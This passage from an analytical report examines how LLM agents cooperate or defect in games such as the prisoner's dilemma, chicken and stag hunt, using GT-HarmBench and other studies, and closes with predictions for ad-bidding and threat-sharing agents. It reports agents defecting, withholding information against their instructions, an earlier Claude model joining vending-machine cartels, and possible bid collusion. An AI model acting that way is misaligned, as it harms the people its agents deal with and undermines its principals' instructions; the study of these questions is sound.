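Cobben and colleagues tried to improve the outcomes in GT-HarmBench by adding text about a message, contract, penalty, payment or mediator. Without any addition, the six models tested reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. The mediator raised this by 31 percentage points and the contract by only 3. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, contracts had worked best.

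The wording explains much of this difference. The mediator's text recommended the action that would contribute to the best joint outcome, so the model only had to follow it. The contract's text stated that the other side had committed to cooperate, but it left the model free to choose. Defection is still the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma after such a commitment. In chicken, driving straight is the best reply to a driver who must swerve, so the payoffs predict the rise in crashes reported earlier. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts, by contrast, changed the agents' payoffs.

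This supports the view that strategic structure predicts which failure occurs, because an intervention that left the incentive to defect in place helped little. It also makes the 31-point gain poor evidence about real mediators, who may not know the best outcome or may have their own interests.

### What the agents were told to want

Studies disagree partly because they instruct their agents differently. For example, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points.

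Instructing agents to maximise points amounts to telling them that only the payoff matters, which the simplest game theory also assumes. An experiment that does this mainly tests whether the agents can find the profitable action. Agents given no goal have to fall back on whatever their training favours.

Most users would give an instruction somewhere in between. A user who says "Find me a good price" gives the agent a goal without saying whether it may bluff or break a promise. In all three of their instructions, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told the model to maximise its final score. In one they also told it to favour cooperation whenever possible, and in another they allowed it to mislead its opponent.

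*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates the effects of instructions from those of payoffs. Its agents are instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue, and an agent neither gains nor loses by sharing information. An agent that withholds information is therefore failing to follow its instructions without a selfish reason.

Instructions don't fully explain how agents behave. The agents in Han and colleagues' experiment were explicitly told to minimise their penalties, but their behaviour still changed with the units.

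### Games with more than one likely outcome

A stag hunt has one equilibrium where both sides choose the stag and another where both choose the safe option. Even if agents respond perfectly to payoffs, the payoffs alone can't predict which one will occur. In the stag hunts of GT-HarmBench, both sides chose the stag in 57% of scenarios and both chose the safe option in about 19%. In the remaining 24%, the choices didn't match or an answer was unusable, even though the same model played both sides.

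In chicken, both sides gave way in 77% of scenarios and only one did in 13%. In the equilibria without randomising, exactly one side gives way. The equilibrium in which both sides randomise is closer to the results. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 and a crash worth −10, each side gives way 92% of the time, so both do 84% of the time. The models may have been randomising in this way or may simply have been cautious, and the overall rate doesn't show which.

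The one-round prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, but even there the prediction can depend on beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks that if it switches from cooperating to defecting, a similar agent will do the same with probability b. Defecting then earns bP + (1 − b)T, so cooperating is at least as good when

b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This threshold is the same as the one for the continuation probability δ in a repeated game, and in the flooding game it is again 1/2. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

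In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score for the other player. Eight almost always defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Six of those eight defected at a score of zero and cooperated every time at 100%, switching to full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

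The models mostly justified cooperation as the best way to serve their own interests. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. Two copies of one model could therefore cooperate in a game where theory predicts defection, or a dishonest agent could exploit a model by claiming to be similar.

Repeated games leave even more open, since the same market can support a price war or a cartel.

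### From simulations to deployments

Most experiments have a model play against itself, but real agents will often meet other models. Cobben and colleagues combined different models' recorded answers to estimate the results of mixed pairs. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 13 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for pairs that included Claude Opus 4.5. The drop was largest for the most cooperative models because their new partners were usually less cooperative.

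Results may also stop holding when a developer releases a new version. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore change how much they cooperate without changing any incentives.

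To connect the games with more practical work, Kumar and colleagues had the 41 models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams with a shared budget. Models that took more from a shared pool in one of the games wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. This held after adjusting for model size and scores on other tests.

The other games gave mixed results. Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate reports. Taking more from a shared resource predicted much higher quality in the version without punishment and much lower quality in the version with it. These two large effects nearly cancel, which often happens when two measures overlap too much for a regression to separate them. The teams also worked for one principal on simulated tasks, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about agents with rival owners.

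The field evidence on German petrol stations and web crawlers fills only part of this gap, because it mostly concerns older or simpler software.

### Will incentives or training decide?

There is a good argument that agents will follow their incentives more closely as they improve. Even the most cooperative models in GT-HarmBench defected when shown only the payoffs, so they can already find the profitable action. The models Affonso tested behaved much alike in auctions and coordination games, which suggests that they share the skills needed to compete. If users adopt whichever agents earn the most, a developer that trains its agents to pass up profitable actions may lose customers.

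But training has mattered more than this argument suggests. In Affonso's tests, Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds but never in the final one. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to join the vending-machine cartels that its predecessor had joined, although it had the same basic opportunity.

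Some of Affonso's comparisons are uneven, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while many of the smaller ones also played other models. But after a partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2%, a gap too large for this difference in opponents to explain.

A model's tendency to cooperate can change from one kind of test to another, so a ranking of models from one may not hold in the other. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash had a cooperation rate of 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano had a rate of 1.5%. The order was reversed in the prisoner's dilemma stories of GT-HarmBench, where two copies of GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 49% of scenarios and two copies of Gemini 3 Flash in 18%. Affonso's games were mostly repeated and used abstract labels, whereas the stories described a single decision.

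The two positions partly concern different time spans. Testing a particular model better predicts what it will do next month, while incentives better predict which behaviour will spread over several years, if users can see the payoffs and switch agents. Those incentives need not favour defection, because contracts or penalties can make cooperation more rewarding. Developers also answer to regulators and to the people their agents deal with, which may protect a cooperative model that earns its users slightly less.

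### A procedure for making a prediction

These questions combine the analysis of payoffs with a test of the agents.

1. Who are the principals, and what does each gain or lose from the agents' choices?
2. When one agent does more of something, does this help or harm the others, and does it give them a reason to do more or less of the same?
3. Would an agent that looked after only its own principal choose the harmful action?
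4. Will the agents meet again, and can they identify and penalise one that defects?
5. What do these models do with the instructions, language and opponents they will have in the deployment?
6. Which agents will users copy once they see the results?

A single principal can write a rule for all its agents. If the answer to the third question is no, the likely problem is poor planning or a mistaken belief, as with the energy agents that drained a reserve that patient, self-interested users would have preserved. If the answer depends on what the other agents do, there may be several stable outcomes, and the agents' expectations will matter as much as the payoffs.

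Answering the fifth question requires running the exact prompts many times, because small changes in wording can reverse a result. The two predictions below are based on reasoning, not field data.

### Advertising agents bidding for the same slots

Suppose 20 advertisers each have an agent that bids for the same advertising slot many times a day. Showing an ad there is worth $10 to each advertiser. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, a random draw settles ties, and each agent learns only whether it won.

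As long as the price is below $10, a higher bid harms the other advertisers and gives them a reason to bid more, so the likely failure is escalation. If everyone bids $6, each agent has a 5% chance of a $4 gain, worth 20 cents on average. An agent that raises its bid to $6.01 gains $3.99. Bids should climb until they are close to $10 and then stop.

Losing bidders pay nothing, so this escalation is milder than in the dollar auction. The platform also gains most of what the advertisers lose. The waste is greater if the agents compete by buying more data or producing more advertisements, because the losers can't recover that money. If the winner paid only the second-highest bid, bidding $10 would be a dominant action and the agents could bid that immediately.

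The agents could try to keep bids at $6. If one defection ended the arrangement for good, each agent would need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.95 to keep to it, which is easy to meet when auctions happen every few minutes. But each agent loses 95% of the draws even when all of them comply, so it can't easily tell when another is cheating.

The choice of model should matter relatively little here, if Affonso's results for auctions carry over. A suggested bid that the platform fills in might matter more.

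Bids that stayed well below $10 for weeks would contradict the prediction. If those bids rose sharply after one agent outbid the rest and later fell back together, the agents would probably be colluding. Bids regularly above $10 would still be escalation, but the payoffs couldn't explain it. The first thing to check would be whether the instructions told the agents to win slots or to earn a profit.

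### Security agents sharing threat reports

Suppose the security agents of ten companies can post reports about new attacks to a feed that all ten can read. A company loses 3 points by preparing a report, and each of the other nine gains 1 point from it. If every company posts one report, each ends up 6 points better off than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a company is 3 points better off if it doesn't post.

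Companies will probably free ride by sharing too little about the attacks they detect. This gets worse when several companies detect the same attack, because only one needs to report it and each can wait for another to do so. Some companies may also forbid their agents to post reports, since a report can reveal that an attacker got in.

The prediction depends on the feed being open to companies that contribute nothing. Members of an open feed can punish a free rider only by withholding their own reports, which also harms other contributors. If the feed excludes non-contributors, a company that stops posting saves 3 points once and loses 6 in every later round, so it does better to keep posting whenever δ is at least 1/3.

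This prediction is less certain than the one about advertising, because models differ so much in how often they cooperate. Agents might share generously in a trial with one model, then stop after an upgrade.

The prediction would be wrong if agents instructed to serve only their own company kept posting useful reports for months, without payment or a rule about access. Another useful test is whether the others post more or less after the largest contributor leaves. If they post more, they had been relying on its reports. If they post less, the reports are probably complements, perhaps because companies act on a warning only when several sources confirm it. In that case the feed would resemble a stag hunt, and members would need penalties less than assurance that others will keep posting.
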